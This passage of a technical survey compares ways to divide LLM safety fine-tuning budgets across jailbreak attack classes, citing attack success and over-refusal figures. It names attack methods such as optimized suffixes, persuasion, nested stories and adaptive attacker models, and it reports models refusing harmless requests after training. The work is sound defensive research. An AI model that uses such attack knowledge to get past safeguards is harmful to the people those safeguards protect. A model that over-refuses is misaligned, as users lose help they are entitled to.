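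Each model trained on a single attack learned to resist that attack, but the resistance transferred weakly and unevenly to other attacks. On Qwen, training on obfuscation raised resistance to nested stories from 4% to 50%, but training on nested stories did not improve resistance to obfuscation. On OLMoE, training on persuasion, rather than obfuscation, helped against nested stories. A transfer constant measured on one model could therefore lead to a bad allocation on another.

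Fine-tuning all parameters seemed to produce much better transfer. After training on persuasion alone, Qwen resisted at least 99% of all three attacks, but it also refused about 97% of the harmless requests. A team that measured only attack success would conclude that persuasion examples protect against all three attacks and stop training on the other two. Transfer estimates are useful for allocating the budget only if the team also measures over-refusal.

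Training on the mixture may protect slightly less well against a given class than training on that class alone. In a test on OLMoE with a separate set of harmful requests, the model trained only on persuasion resisted 96% of persuasive attacks, compared with 87% for the model trained on the mixture. But the persuasion-only model resisted only 55% of obfuscated requests and 54% of nested stories, compared with 99% and 97% for the mixture-trained model. Liang and colleagues tried only one mixture, so their results support covering all three attacks but don't show what share each should get.

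### Harmless examples in the mix

An earlier study varied the kinds of safety data instead of the kinds of attack. Jiang and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and used them to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains harmful and harmless prompts, each in direct and disguised forms. The disguised harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. In the main experiment, the researchers added 50,000 prompts of each type to 300,000 general instructions, and they also trained models without some of the types:

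| Safety data added | ASR, direct requests | ASR, disguised requests | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on direct requests gave little protection against disguised ones. Training on disguised requests helped more against direct ones, but a fifth of those still succeeded. *MIXAT* similarly reports a higher success rate for direct requests after paraphrase-only training. An easy attack class may need a small share of the training examples even when the model already seems to resist it.

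Training on disguised harmless prompts had the clearest benefit. The model trained without any harmless safety data refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding the two harmless types almost eliminated those refusals and raised the success rate of disguised attacks by only 1.5 points. The models trained on fewer types probably also had less safety data in total, so the comparison isn't a clean test of how to divide a fixed number of examples.

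*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the harmful examples the same and added an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. In an eight-billion-parameter model, refusal rates on two sets of such prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts also fell by more than half.

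Here too, adding the harmless prompts increased the total number of training examples. With a fixed budget of 10,000 examples, an equal split between harmless prompts and attacks would leave only 5,000 for attacks. A team could keep more for attacks by concentrating the harmless prompts on the styles the model refuses most often, such as role-play, and by testing whether fewer harmless prompts are enough.

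## Language models trained mainly on the hardest attacks

In those experiments, researchers chose each attack class's share of the budget before training. A team can instead base the allocation on the model's failures, either by giving more weight to the attacks with the highest loss or by training only on the prompts that succeed most often. Researchers have recently tried both on language models. The models usually became harder to attack, but some also refused many more harmless requests.

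### Heavier weights for hard examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested a method called WARDEN, which uses the KL-divergence ball described earlier. WARDEN replaces the mean adversarial loss of each batch with the log-sum-exp loss, which gives more weight to high-loss examples. The attacks, the data and the number of training steps stay the same.

WARDEN was added to three existing methods: CAT, CAPO and MixAT. CAT and CAPO come from Xhonneux and colleagues and train on continuous attacks. CAT includes ordinary questions in its training data to prevent over-refusal, while CAPO uses none and instead keeps the model close to its original version.

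The tests covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters and used 40 harmful requests. The table shows results for CAT and CAPO before and after adding the version of WARDEN that recalculates the temperature for every batch. The last column gives the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

| | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks | Evolved templates | Optimized suffixes | Mean ASR | Harmless requests answered |
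|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 67.5% → 32.5% | 29% → 7.5% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 27.5% | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 25% → 17.5% | 13% → 8.5% | 30% → 17.5% | 22.5% → 5% | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama2-7B, CAPO | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.1% | 85% → 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 2.5% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 0.5% | 2.5% → 2.5% | 32.5% → 17.5% | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
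| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 2.5% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 2% | 2.5% → 0% | 22.5% → 20% | 7.5% → 6.1% | 90% → 97.5% |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 2.5% → 2.5% | 2.5% → 1% | 5% → 2.5% | 32.5% → 20% | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 2.5% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 0% | 22.5% → 17.5% | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

The largest improvement was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where worst-class ASR fell from 67.5% to 32.5%. All four attacks became less successful and direct requests remained the worst class, so the reweighting seems to have improved robustness generally rather than specifically against the worst class. Switching the base method to CAT would have helped at least as much, since CAT without reweighting also had a worst-class ASR of 32.5% on Mistral-7B, with a mean ASR of 10%.

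With CAT, only the suffix attacks still succeeded often. Across the four models, they succeeded on 44 of 160 attempts without WARDEN and 30 of 160 with it. WARDEN may have caused this drop, but separate evaluations of the same model can differ by as much. For the continuously trained Zephyr-7B that Xhonneux and colleagues released, *MIXAT* reports a suffix success rate of 5%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 15%.

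WARDEN had less room to improve on MixAT. On Llama3-8B, suffix attacks succeeded on five requests with MixAT alone and on two with WARDEN added. The other three attacks never succeeded against either model. The MixAT baseline was a released model, so the two models may differ in more than the weighting.

### The cost in harmless requests

On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, WARDEN halved the mean attack success rate, but the model then answered only 19 of the 40 simple harmless requests, down from 39. When attacks make up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, this trade is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does about 470 times as much damage as an unnecessary refusal.

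The lack of ordinary questions in CAPO's training data may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-7B still answered 95% of the harmless requests after the same training. After training with a version of CAT with WARDEN that learned its temperature, Llama3-8B resisted every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests, down from 100%, even though CAT trains on ordinary questions.

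The harmless requests in this test are also easy. The released Zephyr-7B model answered 97.5% of them, compared with 50.8% of the XSTest requests in *MIXAT*. A model that answers 95% of simple requests may therefore still refuse many that resemble attacks.

### Weights on examples, not on attack classes

WARDEN compares the examples within a batch and redistributes the batch's weight among them, without using attack-class labels. With CAT and CAPO, every training attack is continuous, so there are no classes to choose between. With MixAT, each batch starts either from paraphrases or from plain requests, so weights that add up to 1 within each batch can't shift training from one to the other.

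The results therefore show that emphasizing hard examples of one kind of attack can improve resistance to several others. They don't show what happens when an algorithm moves weight from one attack class to another, such as from role-play to multi-turn conversations. A team could come closer to testing this by putting several attack classes in each batch, although the weights would still follow individual losses rather than class averages.

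### How strong the weighting should be

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with CAPO and varied the radius $\varepsilon$, which limits how unequal the weights can be. The mean attack success rate was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger values, while general ability stayed fairly stable. They suggest that more unequal weights concentrate training on too few examples.

A radius of 0.1 is fairly mild overall, but it can still raise a single example's weight in a batch of 64 from 1.6% to just under 10%. The best radius also seems to depend on the model and the base method, since the researchers selected values ranging from 0.05 to 0.8 for their main experiments.

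They also compared three ways of setting the temperature, which determines how sharply the weights favour high losses:

| Training on Mistral-7B with CAPO | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| No reweighting | 44.1% |
| Temperature parameter fixed at 5 | 53.6% |
| Parameter learned, starting from 5 | 36.9% |
| Parameter recalculated for every batch | 20.6% |

The fixed temperature did worse than no reweighting. If the losses in a batch differ by much more than 5, which CAPO's squared loss allows, this temperature puts most of the weight on a few examples. If they differ by less, the weights are almost equal, and the 9.5-point gap is mostly variation between runs. The second explanation seems more likely because the recalculated parameter quickly fell to small values, which it would do only if larger values left the weights too close to equal.

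The learned version probably stayed close to equal weights too. In the published pseudocode, each step changes the parameter by the learning rate times the difference between the radius and the current divergence. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a radius of 0.1, a step can lower the parameter by at most 0.0001, so 1,000 steps would take it from 5 to no less than 4.9. If the learned version did stay close to equal weights, three runs with nearly the same weights had mean ASRs of 36.9%, 44.1% and 53.6%. The 20.6% from recalculating the parameter is well below all three, so it probably reflects a real improvement, but smaller gains in these experiments could be chance.

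### The hardest half of a prompt pool

Another approach is to choose hard prompts before training and discard the rest. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* tests this on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each from the model they planned to train, and had three automatic judges vote on every response. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of its responses that the judges considered harmful.

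On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response and five always did. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 2,388 prompts. They then trained one model on the hardest half of these and another on a random half. In the main comparison, each training set also contained an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

| | WildJailbreak ASR | WildGuardMix ASR | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused (WildJailbreak) | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused (WildGuardMix) | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
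|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest half | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

On both models, training on the hardest half of the prompts gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than training on a random half, but more refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The difference in ASR may understate the effect of difficulty, because a random half contains about half of the hardest prompts. The models also had little to learn from easy prompts. In the easier half of the 8B pool, 76% of prompts elicited harmful responses at most 5% of the time.

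Choosing hard prompts seems to have had a real benefit beyond making the model refuse more of everything. The researchers also trained an 8B model on the random half without harmless prompts, which had an ASR of 3.1% and refused 78.6% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts. A service could match the hardest-half model's 5.1% ASR by randomly sending 58% of requests to this 8B model and the rest to the random-half model in the table. It would then refuse 58% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts, compared with 49% for the hardest-half model. The same calculation for the 3B model gives 75% compared with 66%. On WildGuardMix, the hardest-half model's advantage shrinks to two or three points.

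Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the team's traffic. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half lowered ASR by 2.8 points and raised refusals by 19 points. If half of all jailbreak-like prompts are harmful, training on the hardest half is better when a harmful answer is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If only a tenth are harmful, a harmful answer has to be more than about 61 times as bad.

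### Prompts that always succeed

The five hardest prompts in the pool always drew harmful responses, so the method couldn't use them. It trains the model to give one of its own safe responses, chosen at random, and the model had produced none for these prompts. Prompts that never drew a harmful response left no failure to correct.

Dropping five prompts out of 5,000 makes little difference, but a team that selected its training prompts by the same rule could lose most of its examples of an attack class that nearly always works. X-Teaming nearly always worked against two of the original models in the ReSI experiments.

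Sampling more responses yields a safe one for some of these prompts. If a prompt succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that every sampled response is harmful is 66% with four samples but only 0.1% with 64. For prompts that still have no safe response, *Self-Mined Hardness* suggests having a better-aligned model write one, the target model rephrase it, and the judges check the result.

The difficulty score also does not account for severity. A prompt that draws a mildly harmful response half the time ranks above one that draws dangerous instructions a third of the time. Severity weights like those described earlier could correct this.

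### Harmless prompts in the same budget

Adding jailbreak-like harmless prompts to this training greatly reduced over-refusal. Without them, every training prompt with an elaborate role-play or hypothetical framing was paired with a safe response, often a refusal, so the model could lower its loss by refusing prompts written in that style.

When the researchers trained the 8B model on ordinary harmless prompts alone, it refused 32.4% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, up from 22.4%. Part of the training budget therefore has to go to these look-alikes rather than to attacks, because ordinary harmless prompts are not a substitute.

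Training sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Obidov and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both used an even split, and Yu and colleagues started their training from 15,000 prompts of each kind. The even split looks more like a convention than a tested optimum. The best share of harmless prompts probably depends on how hard the attacks are, since training on the hardest half of the attacks caused more refusals than training on a random half with the same number of harmless prompts.

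DACE also searches for difficult harmless prompts to train the defender on. Its attacker model rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A rewrite of a harmless request counts as successful if the defender refuses it, and the defender loses reward for the refusal.

| | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% → 99.4% | 94.0% → 94.0% |
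| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 98.8% | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 99.2% → 96.0% | 90.8% → 89.4% |

These losses are far smaller than in *Self-Mined Hardness*, but the measurements may not be comparable. The original Llama3.1-8B answered 99.2% of these prompts, whereas *Self-Mined Hardness* reports that the slightly older Llama-3-8B refused 22.4% of prompts from the same benchmark. Differences between the judges could explain some of that gap. DACE also uses a different training method, so its results don't isolate the benefit of hard harmless prompts.

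### Starting with the easy examples

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used difficulty to order their training examples, without discarding the easy ones. They trained three models with eight or nine billion parameters to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, starting from versions whose safety guardrails had been removed. They counted an example as easy if the model's own answer before this training resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one.

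The method divides the examples into three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest examples and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the updated model becomes the reference for measuring change in the next. The table shows how these components affect two attacks, averaged over the three models. One attack adds an optimized suffix, and the other forces the response to begin like a harmful one.

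| Training order | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 34.6% |
| Easy to hard, in fixed order | 29.9% |
| Three stages, random within each | 27.2% |
| One stage, gradually adding harder examples | 23.9% |
| Three stages, gradually adding harder examples | 15.7% |

Across five attacks, the full method reduced the mean attack success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. Kumar and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds, so these results are less likely to be due to chance than results from single runs.

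The growing pool gives hard examples less training than easy ones, because easy examples are available from the start and hard ones only near the end. If the pool starts almost empty, an example's share of the draws is proportional to $1-d$, where $d$ is its difficulty rank from 0 to 1. The easiest tenth then gets about 19% of the draws and the hardest tenth about 1%. The fourth row of the table shows the result of using this schedule on the whole dataset, where it still did much better than random order.

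This seems to contradict the advantage of the hardest half because the models differed in how well they resisted attacks at the start. Llama-3-8B already resisted most attacks, so it could learn much only from hard prompts. The models without guardrails gave harmful responses to 73% to 94% of the requests on three benchmarks, so they could learn something even from easy examples. Kumar and colleagues' method brought only small gains when applied to versions with the original safety training, which had few harmful responses left to remove. A team fixing the last weaknesses of a well-trained chat model is in a situation closer to that of Llama-3-8B.

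### Group DRO for safety examples

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) used group DRO to try to make a language model's safety training survive later fine-tuning, rather than to defend against jailbreaking. Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its safety training, especially if the data contains harmful examples.

They first fine-tuned a safe model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data, and recorded which safety examples the model began to answer harmfully. Those examples formed the vulnerable group, and the rest a larger invulnerable group. They then repeated the safety training from the start, using group DRO to set how often to sample from each group. They also penalized a group's loss after a small, deliberately damaging change to the model's weights, which imitates the effect of later fine-tuning.

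The table shows how often one model gave harmful answers after a simulated customer fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data.

| Sampling during safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | 20.0% |
| Group DRO, with a tenth of the examples in the wrong group | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Fixed probabilities that favour the smaller group | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
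| Invulnerable group only | 34.0% |

Training only on the vulnerable examples was worse than ignoring the groups, because the model sees a small set of examples repeatedly and learns nothing from the larger group. Fixed probabilities did hardly better, so the benefit apparently came from adjusting the shares as the losses changed. Putting examples in the wrong group had little effect, which is encouraging for teams with imperfect labels.

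Across four kinds of customer data, the method reduced the average rate of harmful answers to 24.8%, from 34.5% with ordinary safety training. Groups that the researchers identified with a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, reducing its rate from 33.1% to 22.1%. Weaknesses to jailbreaks often differ between models, so labels for those weaknesses might transfer less well. Chen and colleagues measured harmful answers and accuracy on the customer's task, but not over-refusal.

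### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained a chat model with group DRO over labelled jailbreak classes while keeping the budget fixed. The closest studies each lack part of this:

| Study | Groups in the training data | What adapts to the model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Weights of examples within a batch |
| *Self-Mined Hardness* | None | The choice of prompts, made once |
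| Chen and colleagues | Two, by how easily the model loses its safety | Sampling shares of the groups |
| Obidov and colleagues | Three attack classes | Nothing, since the split is equal |
| Yu and colleagues | 120 combinations of harm and style | The attacker's rewards and the choice of old attacks |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Mathematics problems, by difficulty | Group weights or attempts per problem |

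The experiments by Panaganti and colleagues are a useful model for the budget, because they kept the average number of attempts per problem constant.

For jailbreaks, a team could take one chat model, an equal number of attacks from each of several classes, and harmless prompts in the same styles. It could then train four versions of the model, one each with equal class weights, the best fixed weights from a pilot, group DRO over classes, and log-sum-exp weights over examples. All four would get the same number of training steps and the same share of harmless prompts.

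Comparing group DRO with the fixed weights would show whether adapting the weights during training helps, and comparing it with log-sum-exp weights would show whether class labels help. Such labels helped a lot in Pethick and colleagues' image experiments. The team would have to run fresh attacks on each finished model and adjust all four to the same over-refusal rate before comparing them.

Testing would take a lot of compute. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in one class's ASR requires about 435 test requests per model for that class. At the speed *MIXAT* reports for a full suffix search, those requests would take almost 11 days on one A100 processor. With four versions and three random seeds each, the suffix tests alone would take about 130 days of processor time, compared with at least 48 days for all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A shorter search would take less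 compute but could miss suffixes that still work.

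## Attacks that belong to no training class

Suppose no attack class on a team's list succeeds more than 8% of the time, so no mix of those classes does either. If a tenth of attackers then find a new kind of attack that works 60% of the time, the overall success rate can rise to 13.2%. If all attackers find it, the rate can rise to 60%. None of the allocation rules limits this increase, because they all use only losses on listed classes.

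The guarantee of a worst-class objective covers any mix of prompts in which each prompt belongs to one listed class. A prompt that combines two classes, such as a paraphrase inside a role-play, is a new attack even if both classes are on the list. Combined attacks on image classifiers have succeeded where neither attack alone did.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimization as a training method. The method in effect minimizes a weighted average of the errors in the training environments, so it interpolates between them and doesn't extrapolate. If a misleading clue works in every training environment, it also works in every mixture of them, and no choice of weights will expose it. R2D2 tends to refuse requests with a commanding tone, and that tone may be such a clue. If every training attack is phrased as a command,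 reweighting the attacks can't teach the model to refuse a polite one.

One response is to allow negative class weights, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) does. Suppose three classes have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the weights must add up to 1 with none below −0.5. The highest weighted loss is then 0.45, from weights of −0.5, −0.5 and 2, and it exceeds the loss of any single class. Training on this objective penalizes differences in loss between the classes, in the hope that new attacks will differ from the known ones in the same directions as the known ones differ from each other. But negative weights may not correspond to any possible set of attacks, and a new attack can differ in a way that the known ones don't.

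### Missing prompts and weak attacks

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two errors that adversarial training makes. The quantity it should reduce is

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta}\, \ell(x+\delta, y;\theta)\right]$$

where $q$ is the whole population of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, and $\delta$ is the attacker's alteration. In practice, training replaces $q$ with a finite set of prompts, which may leave out whole kinds of harmful request. It also replaces the maximum with a limited search, which may miss the worst alteration of the prompts it has. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mostly on the search. As a result, a model may resist an elaborate optimized attack and still answer when somebody simply rewords or translates the request.

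Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both errors. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so can propose prompts that would plausibly lead to a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts, tried them on the model they planned to train, and kept the 16 that a judge scored as most effective. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts with continuous attacks added.

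The table shows the share of 100 other harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| | Optimized suffixes | Refined prompts (PAIR) | Random variations | Repeated direct requests | Diffusion-generated prompts | At least one | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
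| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous attacks | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

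Testing the MixAT version of Llama3-8B on only the first four attacks would give a worst-class ASR of 4%, but including the fifth raises it to 77%.

DAT's results are less impressive than its at-least-one ASR suggests, because the fifth attack generates its prompts in the same way as DAT's training data and so is a new class only for the other methods. On the remaining four attacks, DAT's mean ASR on Llama3-8B was 4.5%, about the same as the 4.3% for training on continuous attacks alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was 2.0%, against 8.5% for continuous attacks and 1.8% for MixAT, but DAT also answered fewer harmless requests than the model trained on continuous attacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a missing class protects against that class, but weak evidence that it protects against others.

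The two errors seem to need separate remedies. Training on the diffusion prompts without continuous attacks lowered their success rate to 23%, but random variations still succeeded on 88% of requests. Training with continuous attacks but without the diffusion prompts had the opposite result.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the coverage error. If the diffusion model's prompts are within an average total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, and the loss has absolute value at most $M$, then the loss on generated prompts differs from $R_{\text{pop}}$ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound still allows a difference of 0.2. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for all harmful prompts. $R_{\text{pop}}$ is also an average over prompts, so it can be low even if a rare prompt always works, and a determined attacker looks for such prompts.

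### Where to spend the next example

A team with examples left to buy can spend them on a known weak class or on kinds of attack it has never trained on. Suppose multi-turn conversations make up 10% of attacks and succeed 12% of the time after 500 training examples. If the exponent $\beta$ is 0.5, another 500 would lower their rate to 8.5%, and the overall success rate by 0.35 points. Suppose that 500 examples from unfamiliar sources would instead lower the success rate of unlisted attacks from 60% to 50%. The two purchases are equally good when unlisted attacks make up

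$$u = \frac{p_k\,\Delta_k}{\Delta_{\text{new}}} = \frac{0.1 \times 3.5}{10} = 3.5\%$$

of the total, where $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ are the two reductions in points. If attackers always move to whatever works best, the case for breadth is stronger still. The weakest class is then the unlisted one at 60%, and lowering the 12% doesn't help at all.

$\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is hard to estimate. A team can leave one known class out of training, train one model with each of the two ways of using the extra examples, and test both models on the missing class. Doing this for each of five classes takes ten training runs. The estimate will probably be too optimistic, because a known class is likely to resemble the others more than a new attack would.

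Markasserithodi and colleagues ran a similar comparison. The 43.2% fall in harm scores described earlier came from training a defender on rewrites by an attacker model that had learned without any example jailbreaks. When the researchers repeated the training with prompts from PAIR, one of the five attacks in the test, harm scores fell sharply on PAIR but by only 28.6% on average. This second defender did worse on average even though it had trained on one of the five attacks and the first defender had trained on none. Two further rounds of attack and defense brought the first defender's reduction to 76.0%.

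Some of that breadth came from refusing requests set in fiction. After one round, the broad defender answered 44.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, but only 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games and stories. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. But it answered all 100 ordinary harmless prompts, so a team that checked only those would have missed the problem.

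The generator also has to keep producing varied attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker model converged on a few framings during training, which may be why the defender trained alongside it did poorly against other jailbreaks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with attacks that aim at fixed harmful answers, and reports better robustness after diversifying the training attacks.

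Varied training prompts also need to be effective. Hu and colleagues compared training on the 16 most effective diffusion prompts per behaviour with training on the 16 least effective, after adjusting the models to answer similar shares of harmless requests. Models trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, while those trained on the least effective resisted 39%. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. A team that widens its coverage should therefore test candidate prompts on the model first and discard those that never work.

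Going from one effective prompt per behaviour to 16 lowered the ASR from 54% to 22%. If the ASR follows a power law with no floor, the exponent is about 0.32, and halving the rate takes 8.5 times as many prompts. Adding new wordings for the same 100 behaviours therefore has diminishing returns, as with any other class.

### When one class protects against another

Breadth is the better choice when new examples would help against unlisted attacks and the existing examples don't already do so. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* finds that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and that training on diverse combinations of these skills generalizes well to unseen attacks. If so, a team should collect examples until they cover the skills, which may take far fewer classes than there are named jailbreaks. ReSI's resistance to a multi-turn method outside its training sources also fits this finding.

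Adding more attack classes helps little if training on the existing examples transfers to other attacks. Obidov and colleagues found that AttentionSwitch rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on direct harmful requests alone, compared with 96.6% after training on three attack classes. If nothing transfers, training on a new class protects only against attacks of that class, so the class is worth including only if the team expects attackers to use it.

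The classifier experiments by Howe and colleagues show both situations. Training on the strong suffix search also protected models against the weaker one, so generating examples with the weaker search would have been mostly a waste. But the protection didn't extend reliably to attack strings placed at the beginning of a prompt, and for strings placed nine tenths of the way through, it depended on model size. Large models kept most of their robustness there, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. A small team with a small model therefore needs varied examples more than a pilot on a large model would suggest.

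Howe and colleagues also adversarially trained classifiers with increasing amounts of compute and measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of inputs. If the attacker's compute grows in proportion to $D^s$, where $D$ is the compute for adversarial training, the two grow at the same rate when $s = 1$. In their experiments, $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s = 0.5$, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its compute to double the compute the attacker needs.

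The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack, or the position of its string, differed from those in training. More training on a familiar class is therefore an especially poor way to prepare for an unfamiliar one. Larger models were harder to attack at a given relative amount of training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. The slope also doesn't measure total compute. The defender trains once, whereas the attacker in these experiments needed more compute for each input.

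The attacks in these tests were only mildly novel, since they all added a string of tokens to a text that a classifier had to label. Moving from suffixes to persuasion is a much larger change, and the mixtures tested on chat models show that protection may not carry over.

### Weak groups inside a safe class

The guarantee also doesn't cover the hidden subclasses described earlier. If a class has an average ASR of $a$ and a subclass makes up a share $s$ of it, the subclass's ASR can be as high as $a/s$, up to 100%. With 13 equally sized subclasses and a class average of 5%, one subclass could have an ASR of 65%.

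Brito and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Portuguese on their hate-speech benchmark. It has about 2,000 prompts for each targeted group in each language, enough to measure differences of a few percentage points. In the Qwen-3 family, the share of attacks resisted rose from 2% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% for the one with 32 billion. But the larger model resisted 31% of attacks targeting Black people and only 7% to 8% of those targeting people with mental or physical disabilities.

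The standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. Some increase was inevitable, because a model that resists almost no attacks can't show large differences between groups, but the spread also roughly doubled relative to the average. Model size doesn't fully determine the spread, since a Llama model with one billion parameters resisted 36% of attacks with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

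Not every group needs its own training class. Brito and colleagues trained that small Llama model to prefer a stronger model's refusals to its own harmful answers, leaving out all prompts about Native Americans. The model had resisted 32% of attacks on that group before training, and it resisted 73% afterward. In a second run, they instead left out the most successful of their four attack strategies, and resistance to that strategy rose from 6% to 39%. In relative terms, training cut ASR by 60% for the omitted group and by 35% for the omitted strategy.

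Transfer across targets thus seems easier than transfer across methods, although the evidence comes from one model with one group and one strategy left out. This result suggests using finer classes for testing than for training. A team could train on a few groups, test on all of them, and add examples only for groups where the model remains weak. Brito and colleagues tested no harmless prompts, so the trained model may simply have become more likely to refuse anything that mentions a minority.

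### Attackers who train after the defense

Attacks within a listed class can be new too. In *MIXAT*, testing a retrained model with old prompts understated its attack success rate (ASR). An attacker can go further and train a new attack generator against the finished model.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested the same defended models in both ways. They compared two defenses that train on pairs of prompts, one plain and one disguised by an attacker. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer the disguised prompt as it would answer the plain one. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts match just before it starts to respond.

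The fixed test used jailbreaks made in advance. The adaptive test used a new attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the fixed test, then for the adaptive test.

| Jailbreaks | No defense | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 4.5% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 18.4% → 30% |
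| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 2.4% → 14% | 51.0% → 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 11.2% → 33% | 14.3% → 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 1.0% → 0% | 0% → 15.3% |

On Gemma, the defenses were three points apart on fixed attacks but 24 points apart against adaptive attackers. On Phi-4, BCT had no failures in the fixed test and a 15.3% failure rate in the adaptive one. Most of those failures were on the 15 requests the attacker had practised on, where it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 6% on 85 new requests. The 67% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who wants one particular answer and can practise on it.

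These rises don't prove that the attackers adapted, because a request counted as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 2.4% chance of success, 62% of requests would be broken within 40 attempts, far more than the 14% for ACT on Qwen3-1.7B.

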